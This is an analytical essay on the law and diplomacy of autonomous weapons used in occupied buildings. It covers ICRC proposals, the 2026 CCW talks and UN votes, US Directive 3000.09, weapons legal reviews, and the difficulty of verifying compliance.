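A time limit helps in a different way, by reducing the chance that circumstances change before the weapon fires. Suppose that in any minute there is a 5% chance of a change that would make a planned strike unlawful, such as a fighter losing consciousness or a child running to him. The chance of at least one such change is about 10% over two minutes, 40% over ten minutes and 79% over half an hour. Even a very short activation would not protect the hostage, who was standing beside the fighter from the start.

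The ICRC asks users to allow only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable, and a family being at home is highly foreseeable. This standard does not require commanders to foresee everything a weapon might do, which critics could argue is impossible and has never been legally required of gunners. The paper also treats it as an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it, and compares the use of a weapon with unpredictable effects to "blind firing". By the same reasoning, soldiers who do not know who is in a house cannot lawfully activate a weapon that any of the occupants might trigger.

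#### When a more controllable weapon is available

Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. The ICRC concludes that, even without a new treaty, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, or its use makes a warning impossible, the law may require the commander to choose a slower weapon. Where only autonomous weapons are available, the commander may have to choose one he can stop quickly. A built-in safety feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

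A platoon that has both an autonomous drone and one that waits for human approval would struggle to justify sending the autonomous one into a house just because it is faster. The case is less clear if fighters inside have moved to a cellar that radio signals do not reach. The soldiers may then be unable to approve an attack by the other drone, but they may still be able to call on the people inside to come out, or lay a cable to connect to the drone.

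The duty is weaker if an army has bought only autonomous machines. Its commander could argue that he had no weapon that was easier to control, although he would still have to consider other methods, including waiting. Only a rule that applies before purchase can address that argument.

### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts or bans weapons that states consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent the three years to September 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument.

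#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts argued at length over the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an earlier draft covered an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, put "identify" before "select and engage". (GGE on LAWS is the expert group's usual abbreviation.)

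The extra word could matter a great deal. If a weapon has to do all three things to meet the definition, a manufacturer might argue that a device that fires at any warm shape is excluded because it identifies nothing. It would be strange for rules on autonomous weapons to leave out the crudest kind of shoot-on-detection weapon.

Delegates also had to settle whether the definition covers a system when a person chooses the type of target and the machine selects the individual. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker, apparently the chair, explains that the final definition still covers a system that itself determines which objects to engage within a category or class of targets. An army could therefore not avoid the definition by ordering a weapon to attack "fighters in the house", since the machine would still select which people to shoot.

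In August the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

#### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus early on 5 September. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, the text is non-binding but could lead to treaty negotiations.

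Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text from the talks still defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law of war requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening other provisions.

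Several of the cuts would affect people in a house. The final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Predictability is the basis of the ICRC's second proposed ban, and investigators need traceability to work out why a machine shot someone. The experts also removed references to design and development, which makes it harder to use the text against a weapon before an army has bought it. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war, which leaves out human rights law and therefore police hostage rescues.

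The required human role is also open to interpretation. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that in March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". One government could read this as requiring a soldier to approve each shot in a house, while another could say that a commander exercises enough judgement by deciding to send the machine in. Washington sought flexibility on this in September, and such differences are hard to resolve when every state has to agree.

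The GGE's 2023 report reflects an older, more specific consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the report concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations. These limits resemble part of the ICRC's list, but they don't include the ban on targeting people.

#### Who wants binding rules

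By September, 76 states had called for treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Brazil, on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria, on behalf of the African countries, called for binding rules. In October, a group of 50 countries that included France said it was urgent to establish human control over the use of force. By November, press reports put the number of countries in favour of binding rules at nearly 100.

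Their main arguments concern speed and responsibility. In den Bosch warned in March that technology could overtake states that waited. He also reported that some states think existing law leaves a gap in accountability because it binds states and individuals, not machines. In the house, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular commander or engineer was at fault for the hostage's death, and each might blame the other.

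Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient and prefer national guidelines. *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the American alternative is a five-year process to draft a non-binding instrument. Israel takes a similar position on existing law, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028* (Dias, 2026), which does not quote an Israeli official. Lex International, a campaign funder quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), also names India as a main opponent of negotiations.

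The opponents are right that existing law already forbids the worst case, a machine that shoots everyone in an occupied house. But governments and lawyers disagree about what that law requires of a machine that tries to identify its targets. The ICRC can hardly imagine a lawful use against people, while Wood thinks a reasonably accurate machine could be lawful even if it shot some civilians by mistake. A treaty could settle the question for the states that joined it, but the states most likely to use such weapons might not join.

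China's position is less clear. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes as calculated ambiguity. China abstained when the question came to a vote in New York.

#### The votes in New York

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior reports that 163 states supported it, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

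Support has been broad for several years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the Assembly's first resolution on the subject passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, with 11 abstentions, and the second passed by 166 to 3 a year later, with 15 abstentions. The 2024 resolution only arranged informal consultations, because the United States and a few others opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. The 2026 text made a much stronger demand and received about as many votes. But such resolutions do not legally bind countries that vote against them, and they cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

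#### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state backed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Further procedural objections forced the parties to cancel several formal meetings that week, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

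The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties have not committed to one.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable. States that had only discussed a possible instrument have now agreed to draft one, but those that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".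 (The broadcaster has no connection with the research organisation CNA.)

The ICRC still supports a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, argues for one.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the states that oppose it, a possibility In den Bosch raised in March. States did this with landmines. The CCW first restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most states still found them inadequate and agreed on a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in victims, although some military powers never joined. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because they fear Russia. Governments might also leave a separate treaty on autonomous weapons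 when they most wanted the weapons.

### US Directive 3000.09

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that people can exercise this judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand or approving each shot. A commander could therefore comply by studying a building, setting the weapon's limits and sending it in.

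The directive also requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must establish that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it.

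Limits on time and area offer little protection by themselves. A machine that shot everyone in the house within ten minutes and then shut down would satisfy both limits, although its users would still be breaking the law, which the directive requires them to obey.

Testing could protect occupants better if "realistic" conditions included furnished rooms, dust, frightened residents and fighters who give their rifles to hostages. The directive does not set a maximum rate of false positives, so a weapon could pass every required test without anyone having decided how often it may wrongly target civilians.

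#### Senior review

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The exemptions mainly cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment, so they would not cover a weapon that chose people inside a house as targets.

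The senior review is a real obstacle because three senior officials must approve the weapon. But they review a type of weapon, not a particular operation, and may never hear of the building it is sent into. The local commander decides whether to send it in, under the rules of engagement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

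#### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum with a new AI strategy for the department. He told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose narrower restrictions. The memorandum also provided for a board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute.

Neither measure repealed Directive 3000.09. The presidential order of June 2026 to update it would have made little sense otherwise. But the directive is departmental policy, not a statute, so such a board might be able to waive parts of it. If a company's contract terms had forbidden the use of its model in weapons without human approval, removing those terms would leave only the law and Pentagon policy to prevent that use.

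The deadline for that update passed in September 2026, so a revised directive may differ from the 2023 version described here. For occupied buildings, the most important point is whether any revision still requires senior approval for a weapon that selects people.

### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party, carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

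The ICRC says a legal reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon would be lawful in its "normal or expected" circumstances and manner of use. To do this for an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has to understand what will trigger it and predict what it will then do. The reviewer needs to review it again if its makers, or its own learning software, change how it selects or engages targets.

#### From open terrain to buildings

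Suppose lawyers have approved a drone that attacks soldiers on a stretch of open front line with no civilians. Its makers have tested it in daylight against people whose whole bodies were visible. An officer now wants to send it into the house.

One could argue that an unmodified drone needs no new legal review before soldiers use it indoors. Armies do not ask lawyers to approve a rifle again each time soldiers carry it into a building, and repeated reviews could delay a weapon that soldiers need urgently.

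An autonomous weapon isn't comparable to a rifle because its software identifies people, whereas a soldier with a rifle does that himself and can adapt when he walks through a door. The lawyers approved that software as part of the weapon, and its performance depends on the surroundings. Indoors, its sensors may capture only half a body at two metres through dust. In a family's house, more of the people it encounters are civilians, so civilians would make up a larger share of those it fires at, even with the same error rates.

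Approval for open terrain should not carry over to occupied buildings, because a reviewer who assumed there would be no civilians never considered whether the drone could tell them from fighters. Schmitt's contrast between an empty desert and a town supports a similar conclusion. Directive 3000.09 also treats a substantial change in a weapon's intended environment or targets as a reason for a new senior review.

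Lawyers could approve the drone for stated conditions, such as open ground with no civilians, because a separate review for every street would be impractical. Commanders could copy those conditions into the rules of engagement, and engineers could add a map boundary that disables the weapon near buildings. An officer who needed the drone there in an emergency would have to do without it or ask someone with authority to extend the approval. Asking would take time, but it would make clear who had decided to use the drone outside the conditions in which it had been tested.

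### When a building counts as empty

The ICRC's proposal would keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present, but it does not set a standard for proving that civilians are absent. Some armies might accept an evacuation order as proof, while others might require hours of surveillance, a sensor reading or a search of every room. Anything short of a thorough search may miss captives and people who cannot move.

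In cases of doubt, existing law presumes that a person is a civilian and that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a home, is not a military objective. Neither presumption obliges soldiers to assume that someone is in a silent back room. The first helps a person only after a soldier or sensor has noticed him, and gunfire from a window may be enough to overcome the second.

A new rule could require soldiers to treat every home as occupied by civilians until someone has shown otherwise. Soldiers would rightly object that they can almost never show this under fire, so the rule would almost never let them use an autonomous weapon in a residential building. The surest way to establish who is inside is to search the house, which is the task the weapon was supposed to perform. If an unarmed robot searches first and finds only two fighters, the soldiers will know where they are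 and a person can decide whether to attack each one, which leaves much less reason to let a weapon choose.

Even a reliable finding about who is inside a building can become outdated, because a neighbour may come in through the back door to look for her son. The soldiers would therefore have to watch every entrance from the end of the search until the autonomous weapon had finished.

### Who checks compliance

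Compliance is hard to verify because the difference between a drone that requires human approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting. Inspectors can count missiles or examine a mine's trigger, but they cannot tell by looking at an indoor drone whether it would wait for approval, and its owner could change the setting after they left.

The CCW has no inspectorate to examine such weapons. In November 2026, procedural disputes prevented its members from even reviewing how well they were implementing the existing rules. States carry out their own legal reviews and rarely publish the results. In the United States, the same department seeks the weapon, writes the directive, conducts the reviews and can grant waivers.

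A treaty could require armies to keep logs of each engagement and show them to an outside body after a civilian death. Governments would resist, since anyone who read the logs could learn how their weapons recognise targets and therefore how to deceive them. Requiring the outside body to keep the logs secret might ease part of that concern, but states would have to trust it with some of their most sensitive software.

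Without such access, outsiders depend on survivors, leaks and wreckage like that recovered in Zaporizhzhia, on territory Ukraine controlled. But after an attack inside a house, the army that sent the machine would probably hold the building, the wreckage and the only copy of the log.
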